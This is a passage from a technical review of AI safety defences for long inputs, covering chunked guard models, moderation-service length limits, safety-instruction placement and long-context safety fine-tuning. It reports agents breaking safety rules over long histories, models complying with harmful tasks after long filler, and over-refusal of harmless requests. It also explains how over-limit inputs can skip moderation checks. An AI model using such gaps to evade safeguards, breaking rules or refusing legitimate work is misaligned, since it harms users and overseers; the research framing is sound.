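| Test set | Guard alone | Routed chunking | Routed sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongGuard | 83.1% | 70.6% | 78.1% |
| Long responses from Qwen3GuardTest | 73.7% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Long responses from ReasoningShieldTest | 75.2% | 76.3% | 84.2% |

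On the LongGuard set, chunking raises the share of safe inputs wrongly flagged from 16.9% to 29.4%. The F1 score still improves because 58% of the set is unsafe, a far larger share than most services receive. Calculated from F1 and precision, recall on unsafe inputs rises from about 54% to 84%. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 long inputs were unsafe, chunking would help the guards catch about 30 more unsafe inputs but make them wrongly flag about 1,240 more safe ones, or roughly 40 extra false alarms for each extra detection. Some of the safe texts came from benchmarks of harmless questions that look dangerous, so the ratio may be better in everyday use.

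A guard can reduce the trade-off by requiring more than one suspicious piece. Ronchetti tested this on kNNGuard, which classifies an input by comparing a language model's internal state with its states for 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. His version scores the input at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores, so one piece cannot decide the outcome alone. He measured AUROC, the probability that the guard ranks a random unsafe text above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. On inputs over 1,000 tokens, the original guard had an AUROC of 0.554. Using longer texts as reference examples raised this to 0.722, and adding the averaged scores raised it to 0.828.

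The first of those steps suggests that training guards on long texts might also help. The harmful subject ran through the whole of Ronchetti's long prompts, so dilution was not the main problem. The reference examples were too short to resemble the prompts. Other guards may have a similar problem, because their developers train them mostly on short texts. Chen and colleagues did not test any retraining.

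Averaging has a drawback if only one piece in 128 is unsafe, because the second-highest score then comes from harmless text. A developer could instead send each flagged piece to a slower, more accurate guard before blocking anything. This would add little computation if flags were rare.

### Harm that spans several pieces

Every unsafe text in LongGuard is unsafe by itself, so the test cannot measure what chunking misses when the harm depends on several parts of the input. For example, a user might paste in a long safety manual that names a toxic gas on one page and the conditions that produce it on another, then ask how to fill a room with "the gas from section 4". A guard model that checks each chunk separately may classify them all as harmless.

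A piece boundary can also cut through a single unsafe passage. With pieces of 256 words, this happens to a 100-word passage about 39% of the time. The guard may still flag the larger part, but a short request can lose its meaning when its verb and object end up in different pieces.

Overlapping windows deal with this second problem. If each 256-word window starts 128 words after the previous one, any passage of up to 128 words fits inside at least one window. This roughly doubles the number of windows, from 128 to 255, which means more computing and more false alarms. A community-built client for OpenAI's moderation service, documented by RageAgainstThePixel, offers this option. The developer sets the size of each piece and the number of characters it repeats from the previous one, and the check stops at the first flagged piece.

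Overlap does not help when the related parts are thousands of words apart. In that case, the system could summarize each piece and have the guard read the summaries together, or attach the user's question to every piece. Summaries would let the guard consider distant parts together, but they might omit a crucial detail, such as a quantity. Attaching the question would work for the safety manual only if the piece that names the gas also contained enough of the other related parts. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ronchetti tested these ideas on harmful content.

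Ronchetti did test a different task that depends on connecting separate parts of an input: detecting answers that the retrieved passage does not support. The part of kNNGuard that compares the meaning of whole texts stayed close to chance (0.46 to 0.56), even when he split the text into 256-token pieces so that nothing was cut off. Splitting the text is evidently not enough when the verdict depends on how two parts of it relate.

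### Input limits of moderation services

Many developers use a hosted moderation service instead of running their own guard. These services differ in how much text they accept and in what they return when a text is too long.

Google's Model Armor screens up to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters, for harmful content and for attempts to manipulate the model, according to Google Cloud. If the filter finds a match in a longer text, the service reports it as usual. If it finds none, the service returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND", with a message that the text exceeded the limit. An application that checks only for a match would let the text through. The service also skips files larger than 4 MB. Its real-time streaming mode has no token limit. The limit for the manipulation filter has grown from 10,000 tokens in July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release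 notes*.

Microsoft's limits are much lower. *Content Safety Service*, a 2023 API reference, gives a limit of 10,000 characters per text for Microsoft's harm classifier. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for manipulation attempts, has the same limit for the user's prompt and for the documents, and Microsoft warns that longer inputs cause an error. The current guide, *Prompt Shields*, still lists excessive length among the common causes of failed requests. TrueFoundry, whose gateway sits between applications and AI services, splits long prompts into pieces of at most 9,500 characters to stay under the limit.

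API7's gateway checks text in pieces of up to 10,000 characters, one after another, according to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. Each call has a time limit but the whole check does not, so the delay grows with the length of the input. A 32,768-word document has roughly 200,000 characters and needs about 20 calls in a row. By default, the gateway blocks the request if a check fails or times out.

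Splitting a text to fit the service's limit avoids the error but may not reduce dilution much, because a 10,000-character piece still has about 1,700 words. In LongGuard, average unsafe recall had already fallen to 61% at 1,024 words and was 44% at 4,096, and splitting worked best with pieces of 128 to 256 words. Chen and colleagues tested only open models, so Microsoft's classifiers may do better or worse on 1,700-word pieces.

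OpenAI's moderation guide limits images to 20 MB but gives no maximum length for text and no rule for truncating it. In practice, the rate limits act as a ceiling. The *omni-moderation* page lists a limit of 10,000 tokens per minute on the free tier and the first paid tier, rising to 500,000 on the highest. The same 32,768-word document is about 49,000 tokens, nearly five times the lowest limit. When a developer requests moderation together with a generated answer, the result can contain an error instead of scores, and OpenAI advises checking for this before reading them.

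OpenAI's documentation offers little guidance on how accurate its moderation model is on long texts. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results by category of harm, not by length, and the public datasets it names consist largely of short texts such as tweets and online comments. A developer who plans to send the model whole documents would first have to measure the loss of accuracy, for instance by placing known unsafe texts at different points in the company's own files.

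## Safety instructions placed near the question

A safety instruction is text in the prompt that tells the model to consider harm and to decline or answer safely. Adding one takes a developer minutes because it requires no second model or retraining. In tests on small models, safety instructions restored nearly half of the refusals lost to retrieval, and a strongly worded one did better than that on long documents. Most of these tests added or reworded an instruction without moving it, so it is much less certain whether the instruction has to be close to the question.

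### Where the instruction can go

Let *s* be the safety instruction, D_k the retrieved passages (or one long document) and *q* the question. The main arrangements are:

- **System prompt only:** s ⊕ D_k ⊕ q. The developer's instructions open the context, and all the documents come between them and the question.
- **After the documents:** D_k ⊕ s ⊕ q. The instruction is next to the question, either just before it or just after it.
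- **Both sides:** s ⊕ D_k ⊕ s ⊕ q. The second copy can repeat the full text or only point back to it.
- **Self-check:** the prompt tells the model to stop at a certain step, such as before it writes a search query or before it gives its answer, and consider whether to continue.

Placing safety instructions on both sides of the request goes back to the self-reminder, which Fangzhao Wu, Yueqi Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023 to protect ChatGPT against prompts designed to defeat its safety training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reproduces its wording. One line before the request asks the model to be responsible, and another after it repeats that the model "should not generate harmful or misleading content". Only a short request separated the two lines in 2023, but thousands of words could separate them in a RAG system. Researchers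 also use the name "self-reminder" loosely, and the version in *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) has only the closing line.

### Why position might matter

The most obvious reason to put safety instructions near the question is that models follow nearby instructions better. Several experiments show this, though none of them moved a safety instruction. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in long documents, moving the task instructions improved accuracy on the gaps near them and lowered it on those further away. Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents were better at carrying out harmful tasks when the filler text came before the task than when it came after, and suggest that the shorter distance between the task and its execution explains this. Nearness may therefore strengthen any instruction, including a harmful request that the developer wants the model to refuse.

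A safety reminder also competes with other instructions. A RAG prompt tells the model to answer from the documents, and models tend to follow a later instruction over an earlier one. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions inside realistic prompts, files and notes. In 25 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode, the model followed the later one more than half the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction, which came first, 76–85% of the time when the two instructions stood alone, but only 46–70% when other text surrounded them. The added text made the prompts more realistic but also changed their length and some of their content, so any of these changes could have caused the drop. If the pattern holds for safety instructions, placing a reminder after the documents should make the model more likely to follow it over the instruction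 to answer from them. The user's question would still come later unless the reminder follows it.

The third argument, that models neglect the middle of a long input, is weaker than it looks. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) summarizes the original finding that models answer questions best when the relevant fact is at the start or end of the context. It also points out that such studies test whether a model can look up a single fact, while a standing rule has to apply throughout. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested lists of instructions and found that models generally followed those in the middle about as well as the first and last. A system prompt is also at the start of the context, which should be one of the better positions. The argument does fit an instruction halfway through a long system prompt, or one that a user gave in the middle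 of a long conversation.

### Safety prompts on long documents

Lu and colleagues added two safety prompts to their benchmark of long documents with unsafe instructions. One was the self-reminder. The other, goal prioritization, is a longer prompt from 2023 that ranks safety above helpfulness, tells the model to refuse if an answer could be harmful, and gives an example. The share of safe cases was:

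| Model | No safety prompt | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization | Goal prioritization, no document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 93.5% |

Adding a few lines of text produced these large gains. With goal prioritization, three of the four models were safer with a document than they had been with neither a document nor a safety prompt, and Qwen came within a point of that level (76.6%).

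The document still has some effect, though part of the gap arises because a case with a document must pass in both orders. If the document had no effect on Qwen, at least 87.0% of cases should have passed in both orders, but only 75.8% did. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 95.8%, so the stricter scoring could account for nearly all of its remaining gap.

Switching from the self-reminder to goal prioritization raised the score by 8 points for GPT-4o and 30 for Qwen, so wording matters a good deal. Lu and colleagues varied the position of the question but not that of the safety prompt, so their results cannot show how the prompt's placement affects safety. Every instruction in the benchmark invites an unsafe answer, so a prompt that made the model refuse everything would have scored 100%.

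### Self-checks in search agents

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested safety prompts on agents that search for information. They used five models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and GPT-4o-mini. Each ran as a Wikipedia agent and as two web agents, one built with the Agno software and one with AutoGen. Of the four sets of requests, those from BBQ and AIR-Bench invite stereotyped or discriminatory answers, and those from XSTest and SafeArena ask for help with harmful tasks.

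The safety prompts were two self-checks, always used together. Before searching, the agent had to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns and, if there were any, "adjust the query for neutrality or explain why it can't proceed". After drafting an answer, the agent had to check the draft for accuracy, relevance and ethical alignment, and revise it if necessary.

Averaged over the three agents and four sets of requests, the refusal rates in their results come to:

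| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval | Retrieval and safety prompts | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.8% | 59.4% | 74.1% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.3% | 63.7% | 81.5% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 84.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.8% | 64.5% | 71.6% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.8% | 71.0% | 73.9% | 27% |

The averages hide a wide spread. These three agents show the range:

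| Agent | Requests | No retrieval | With retrieval | Retrieval and safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, web (AutoGen) | SafeArena | 82% | 61% | 82% |
| Qwen, web (Agno) | XSTest | 96% | 55% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Wikipedia | XSTest | 96% | 85% | 76% |

With the safety prompts, the Llama agent's refusal rate recovered fully, and the Qwen agent's recovered about half of its loss. The GPT-4o-mini agent refused less often with the prompts than without them, but the 95% confidence intervals for those two rates overlap, so the drop may be noise.

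In tests by Yu and colleagues, safety prompts restored an average of 10 of the 22 points that refusal rates had lost with retrieval. Refusals rose in 50 of the 60 combinations of model, agent and request set, and fell in nine. The refusal rate returned to its level without retrieval in only two: Llama's web agent on SafeArena and Qwen's Wikipedia agent on BBQ. Their text mentions only the second. Yu and colleagues conclude that prompt-level mitigation fails, and their results support this if success means a full return to the rate without retrieval. But "limited", the word they use for the gains elsewhere, describes the results better.

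They suggest that the shortfall may occur because an agent's instructions to retrieve and answer override its safety instructions. Their test cannot confirm this because they did not vary the instructions to retrieve and answer. Developers also cannot use the test to decide which of the two self-checks to keep.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model can respond safely without refusing. The check before searching allows this, since the agent may make the query neutral and continue. Yu and colleagues also scored the safety of answers from 1 to 5. For GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent on XSTest, the score rose slightly, from 4.76 to 4.84, while refusals fell. Over the two sets of harmful requests, the safety prompts raised the score in 26 of 30 comparisons, including all six for GPT-4o-mini, which had seemed to benefit least.

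When the model can act, it also matters when it refuses. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small percentage of their agents' refusals came after the agent had started the task. By then it may already have gathered information or called outside tools, yet the refusal counts the same as an immediate one. A self-check before the first search could prevent some of this, but a check on the final answer would come too late.

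The biggest gap is the harmless requests. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often agents with safety prompts refused these, so the extra refusals could reflect better judgment or just more refusing. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* the share of safe ones. Then

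d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model tells safe and unsafe requests apart better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more of both.

They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each in a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a fallback rule such as refusing when in doubt. The clearer prompts mostly made the models more willing to refuse. From the vague to the fallback version, average *c* fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while average d′ hardly changed (2.36 to 2.41). Those averages correspond to refusal rates rising from 75% to 80% for unsafe requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% for safe ones.

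The requests were short and came without documents, and long inputs may be different. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested a system prompt telling the model to check, before it answers, whether the pieces of its input add up to something harmful. On inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, it changed three models as follows:

| Model | Safe responses to harmful inputs | Over-refusal |
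|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

If each safe response is counted as a refusal, which is only roughly right, d′ rose for all three models. For GPT-4.1, it rose from about 1.0 to 2.8. This may be because a model already detects the harm in a short, openly harmful request, so the instruction can only change how readily it refuses, whereas in a long input it may miss the harm, so an instruction to look for it helps. GPT-5.2's gain still came with refusals of more than one in eight of the sensitive but harmless questions.

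### Tests that move or repeat the instruction

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied only the position or repetition of a safety instruction in prompts where documents surround a harmful question. The closest evidence comes from agents that have to remember a rule.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, gave agents harmless jobs with a safety rule attached, such as cleaning an inbox but asking before deleting any email. In one version the current task restated the rule. In the other, the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation and still applied. Each of the 103 scenarios had a short and a long version, and the researchers ran everything five times. With a long history, the agents finished the job but broke the rule in this share of runs:

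| Model | Rule restated in the task | Rule only in the history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 25.0% |

Restating the rule made almost no difference to the five larger models when the history was short, which is good evidence that distance causes the failures, at least for rules of this kind. GPT-5.5 finished about as many jobs either way (89.7% and 88.7%), so restating the rule made it safer without making it do less.

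Still, the agent only had to keep track of what the user wanted. A model given a harmful question and five Wikipedia passages has to decide whether to answer, and it has already been trained to refuse some requests. Restating a rule also both repeats it and moves it closer, so the result does not separate the effect of nearness from that of repetition.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) adds that agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Agents read a policy file near the start of a long debugging session and then had to follow its eight rules. Between turns 5 and 16, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, while it included a required incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.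 According to Gamage, repeating the rules before compliance drops restores it, but the right time to repeat them is hard to estimate. Mistral's compliance fell below half at an estimated 10.6 turns, with a confidence interval from 5 to 16.7.

Gamage tested formatting rules, not safety rules. Safety rules may well fade more slowly, because safety training reinforces them. But if safety prohibitions also fade faster than safety requirements, most safety instructions are vulnerable, because they tell the model what not to do. A self-check that requires the model to write down its assessment might last longer.

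Two other studies compared placements for instructions unrelated to harm. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed the same instructions about how to carry out a task 26% of the time when they appeared in a tool's description and 65% when they were repeated. But the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared repeating a full character description with repeating a short reminder to stay in character. The full description did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

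A direct test would not be hard to run. It would keep the questions, passages and wording fixed, put the instruction in each possible position, and measure both harmful rate and over-refusal. Replacing the second copy of the instruction with neutral text would show whether the extra words alone have an effect. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses part of this design, placing a safety instruction before or after harmless questions about images. RAG-Safety-Bench could supply harmful questions with matching documents, but the harmless questions would have to come from elsewhere.

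### Reminders in use

Anthropic repeats instructions in its chat product. Its system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, tells the model that it may forget its instructions over long conversations and that Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message. The model should follow a reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal. This placement puts the reminder as close to the question as possible, but the model might respond to it as if the user had written it.

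Shen and colleagues propose a defence that adds safety reminders selectively. A language model stores each safety rule with the situations it covers and pastes the rule into the current task only when the task matches one of those situations. A separate check then blocks actions that break the rule. GPT-5.5 broke no rules with both parts running, so this result does not show how much the pasted rule contributed. Selection works for specific rules, such as asking before deleting emails. For harmful questions, the system would first have to recognize that a question is risky, and if it could do that reliably, it could refuse the question directly.

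### What the instruction costs

Safety instructions add little text to the input. The self-reminder's closing line has 15 words, about 0.3% of the length of the average document in Lu and colleagues' benchmark. In *ContextEcho* (2026), which studied how coding assistants' style changes over long sessions, placing an instruction on both sides of the session took about 160 tokens. A single insertion that included a short demonstration took about 78 tokens and worked equally well. Self-checks add more overhead because the user has to wait for the model to write its assessment before it searches or answers.

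Position has a larger effect on prompt caching, which saves money by reusing computation when the start of an input matches that of an earlier request. Adding a reminder after a long document leaves the cached part unchanged. If a developer instead edits the system prompt to suit each question, the model must reprocess everything after the edit, including the document. In a conversation, moving the reminder to the newest message changes the previous message, so the model must reprocess the text from there on. Leaving the old reminders in place avoids this, but a 50-token reminder then adds 1,500 tokens over 30 turns. Caching does not improve compliance, as Gamage points out, because a cached instruction gets no more attention than an uncached one.

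Instructions can also change how a model writes. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the system prompt in place and increased small Qwen models' attention to it. With an instruction to answer only in French, the share of long outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the smallest model. But for a slightly larger model, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19% to 56–69%. The outputs were forced to a fixed length, and much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended, so ordinary answers would probably be affected less. A safety reminder repeated at every turn could have a similar but milder effect, adding warnings to answers that don't need them.

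The wording of a safety instruction can steer a model towards responses other than refusal. In tests by Gupta and Tanwisuth, prompts that asked for safe alternatives raised the share of responses offering them from 2.8% to 6.8%, and prompts about resolving ambiguity raised the share asking clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. For a pharmacist asking about a toxic dose, a question about the purpose is less of a nuisance than a refusal, but it still delays the answer. Developers who can retrain the model may need fewer such instructions, since they can add long documents to its safety training.

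## Fine-tuning for safety on long documents

A developer who controls a model's weights can train it on harmful requests that come with long documents. In the main published test, this raised the share of safe choices in six small models by 3 to 15 percentage points. For the two models with a direct comparison, training on the same questions without the documents produced more than 60% of the gain, so the long text may matter less than the choice of questions.

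### What changes when the examples are long

Supervised safety fine-tuning gives the model a harmful request together with a safe response and adjusts the weights to make that response more likely. The training minimizes

L = − Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_t is token number *t* of the safe response, y_<t is the part of the response before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. Developers mix such pairs with ordinary questions and answers. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), earlier work found that a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

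With long examples, the input x becomes D ⊕ q, a document followed by the question. The response stays short, so the model learns from about as many target words as before, but it has to process the whole document to predict them. The training input then looks more like what the deployed model will receive. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that refusals become unstable in long contexts because training concentrates on short sequences, leaving long tasks outside the training distribution.

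### Making an example

LongSafety, the training set by Huang and colleagues (not the benchmark of the same name by Lu and colleagues), has about 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Its eight tasks fall into three groups, depending on where the harm is.

In the first group, the question is the problem and the text around it is harmless. One of these tasks, KeywordRAG, comes close to ordinary retrieval:

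1. Take a question for which an existing safety dataset has one safe and one unsafe answer.
2. Have Llama-3.1-8B pick out the question's keywords, and fetch the introductions of the matching Wikipedia articles.
3. Join the text and the question into one prompt, with the safe answer as the target.

Two other tasks in this group also provide source material: one pairs legal questions with the web pages they link to, and the other pairs medical exam questions with a textbook chapter. Both call for a good answer, so some of the training rewards helpful answers.

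In the second group, part of the text is harmful. Huang and colleagues wrote harmful statements and safe responses by hand, then inserted each statement into texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, at intervals of 5% of the text's length. The question is about the inserted statement, and the target output is the safe response. In a variant called CountingCrimes, the inserted text includes both good deeds and crimes, and the model must list only the crimes, so refusing would be a mistake because the task is to recognize harm.

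In the third group, all of the text is harmful. Each example starts with 10 to 200 conversations in which an assistant gives bad answers. These come from the rejected side of HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferred and rejected replies. The last conversation ends with the preferred reply instead. This trains the model to answer safely after a long series of unsafe answers.

Two PhD students checked 350 of the examples to see whether the context, question and answer fit together. Their agreement was good in all three groups, with kappa between 0.77 and 0.88.

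### Training and results

Huang and colleagues trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and InternLM families. Each run took 1,000 steps of eight examples, so each model used at most 8,000 of the 17,000 examples. Training the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models required 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 steps, or 3,200 examples. The maximum training length was 32,000 tokens, well below the average length of the examples. Huang and colleagues do not explain whether they truncated or dropped the longer ones.

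The test, LongSafetyBench, has 1,000 multiple-choice questions on ten tasks. The four options usually represent a misunderstanding of the task, a failure to find the relevant information, an unsafe answer that shows some awareness of the risk, and a safe answer. The *safe-response* score is the share of questions on which the model picks the safe answer. *Harm awareness* also counts the unsafe answers that acknowledge the risk. The results for the two models that Huang and colleagues studied most closely were:

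| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response | 43.2 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 66.5 |
| Harm awareness | 63.0 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 76.3 |
| Safe response, harmful question | 57.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Safe response, partly harmful text | 42.8 | 47.4 | 60.7 | 66.3 |
| Safe response, fully harmful text | 29.9 | 41.9 | 54.1 | 71.2 |
| Safe response at 64,000 tokens | 48.8 | 52.2 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
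| Safe response at 128,000 tokens | 49.3 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 64.6 |
| General ability, short inputs | 58.1 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| General ability, long inputs | 35.2 | 36.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

Llama improved by recognizing harm more often. It recognized the harm but still chose an unsafe answer on 19.8% of questions before training and 21.8% after. For Qwen, this share fell from 19.1% to 9.8%, so most of its improvement came from choosing safe answers when it recognized the harm.

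The harmful questions paired with harmless text are closest to the RAG failures that An and colleagues described. On these questions, Qwen improved by almost 26 points and Llama by 6.

Qwen kept its gain at two and four times the training length, but Llama's shrank to 3.4 points at 64,000 tokens and 1.4 at 128,000. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points if the errors are independent. The margin should be smaller here because the model answered the same questions before and after training, but a 1.4-point gain could easily be due to chance. Untuned Llama also scored higher at 64,000 tokens than in the main test, where the limit was 32,000. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues shortened overlong test documents by cutting text from the middle, which could remove the statement a question was about.

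General ability held up on average, but results varied across tests. The gains on short inputs came from ARC, a set of school science questions, while scores on the broader MMLU test hardly changed. Llama lost 1.6 points on LongBench v2, the harder of the two long-input tests. Qwen scored 73.2 on MMLU after tuning. Its untuned score is 73.2 in one of the paper's tables and 75.2 in another, so it lost either nothing or two points.

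### Long data against short data

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety examples combined with general long-context training cannot produce long-context safety. Their evidence is a set of runs that mixed different safety data, in equal parts, with LongAlign, a collection of ordinary long-document tasks. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are standard safety datasets made of short conversations. The safe-response scores were:

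| Safety data mixed with LongAlign | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model, no LongAlign) | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety questions without their long contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Full LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 |

On a test built from documents of about 42,000 tokens, the full LongSafety data raised Llama's score by 11.3 points. The short version, combined with long general data from LongAlign, raised it by 7.2, or 64% as much. For Qwen, the gains were 12.2 and 7.6 points, or 62%. The standard safety sets did much worse, even though they were also combined with LongAlign. Using LongSafety's questions and answers instead of a standard set added 4 to 8 points, and including the long contexts added another 4 to 5.

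The standard datasets are a weak comparison. Training with BeaverTails lowered Llama's safety score from 5.9 to 2.9 on SALAD-Bench, a test of short attack prompts. A dataset that fails to improve safety on short prompts is unlikely to improve it on long ones, whatever the length of its examples.

The remaining 4 to 5 points can't be attributed to length alone, because removing the context also removed content. In the partly harmful tasks, the harmful statement is inside the context, so the short version trains the model on a question about a text it can't see. In the fully harmful task, only the last conversation remains, so the unsafe record that the model should learn to resist is gone. A fairer short version would keep the inserted statement with a paragraph on either side, or three bad conversations in place of 200. If training on that version worked as well as training on the full data,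 the 4 to 5 points would be due to the missing content and not to length.

The results on short prompts support the same conclusion. On SALAD-Bench, Llama scored 13.8 after training on the short version and 33.7 after training on the full version, and Qwen scored 14.7 and 35.7. The long contexts helped most on this test, which has no long inputs. Practice at resisting hostile or misleading text would explain that better than practice at reading long documents, and a few hundred words might provide enough of it.

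No run used LongAlign alone, so it is unclear how much of the 7-point gain came from general practice with long documents. The small gains with HH-RLHF and BeaverTails suggest that it was not much. Each score seems to come from a single run, and other changes to the recipe moved the results by similar amounts. For example, adding LongAlign to the full LongSafety data raised Llama's score by 3.9 points and lowered Qwen's by 2.8.

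The claim that long-context safety needs long data is only partly supported. Examples with context worked better than examples without it for both models, so developers should include some if they can. But the experiment does not show that the context has to be long, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that unrelated harmless text made their models safer, which is also evidence against length being the main problem. It would be sensible to start with safety examples that have the right kinds of question and a few passages each, and add very long ones only if a test shows that they help. This would save a lot of computation, since 8,000 examples come to 256 million tokens at 32,000 tokens each, compared with 16 million at 2,000 tokens each.

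### Choosing a safe answer and writing one

In LongSafetyBench, Huang and colleagues took the option letter to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the models never wrote one. The before-and-after responses in the paper's case study are also the text of the options the models selected. Recognizing a refusal in a list of four is easier than producing one unprompted, particularly when the other options include an openly harmful answer. A model that picks the right letter may still write out the dangerous steps when asked an open question.

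The test also resembles the training data. Five of its ten tasks also appear in the training data, and the same team built all the tasks with similar methods. The models were small and dated from 2024 or early 2025. The two largest gains and losses came from models in different families, so it is hard to predict from these results what a newer model would do. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, improved overall but fell from 52.5 to 43.5 on partly harmful texts.

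A stronger test could run Huang and colleagues' tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the harmful questions and documents that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used to test the untuned versions, which they let write full answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, a retrieval test on which untuned Llama answered 87.8% correctly when it had the right document. Running the tuned models on these too would show whether safety training had made them worse at ordinary retrieval.

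### Did the models just learn to refuse?

Huang and colleagues report no over-refusal test in the main text or the appendix. The closest thing is CountingCrimes, where one wrong option is a refusal and the scoring guide describes a model that picks it as "overly aligned". But they do not report scores for individual tasks.

The reported averages give some reason for concern that training simply made the models more likely to refuse. Across the six models, the safe-response score rose by an average of 1.3 points on tasks that were in the training data and 11.9 points on tasks that were not, although training normally helps most on familiar tasks. More frequent refusals would produce this pattern. Five tasks appear in both the training data and the evaluation, and on two of them, CountingCrimes and the medical exam questions, declining to answer loses the point. On most of the unfamiliar tasks,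 refusing is a safe choice. More frequent refusals would also explain the fall in Llama-3.2-3B's score on partly harmful texts, since that group includes CountingCrimes and a task whose safe answer is a list of legitimate methods. Other explanations are possible, and scores by task would help to decide between them.

In the case study, someone who claims to be a cybersecurity analyst asks about common hacking techniques, the tools hackers prefer and their usual procedures. Before training, Llama chose an answer that named well-known types of attack and two standard security tools, and warned that the tactics are illegal. After training, both models chose a flat refusal, which the benchmark counts as a success. The claimed job may be a pretext, but a real analyst could find everything in the earlier answer in an introductory textbook.

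Research on short prompts suggests how such refusals develop. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that models learn to refuse in response to both harmful and harmless cues in the training requests. With long examples, the presence of a document could become such a cue if most documents in the safety data are followed by a refusal. The legal and medical examples in LongSafety should partly offset this.

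The form of the refusal matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on different numbers of safety examples and measured how often the model still helped with harmless requests from XSTest that look dangerous:

| Safety examples | Response is a bare refusal | Response gives only the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% |

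With either kind of response, the models complied with at most 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. More bare refusals therefore made the models much less helpful and almost no safer. A developer who builds long examples could write target responses that explain the danger and omit the stock apology.

Training on long harmful contexts need not increase over-refusal. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were long records of bad behaviour that ended in a proper response, and others were number puzzles to solve from examples or harmless conversations of varying length. After training, the model almost always responded appropriately to the longest attacks tested, which had often succeeded before. It also refused fewer of 200 harmless but suspicious-looking requests, and still refused harmful requests.

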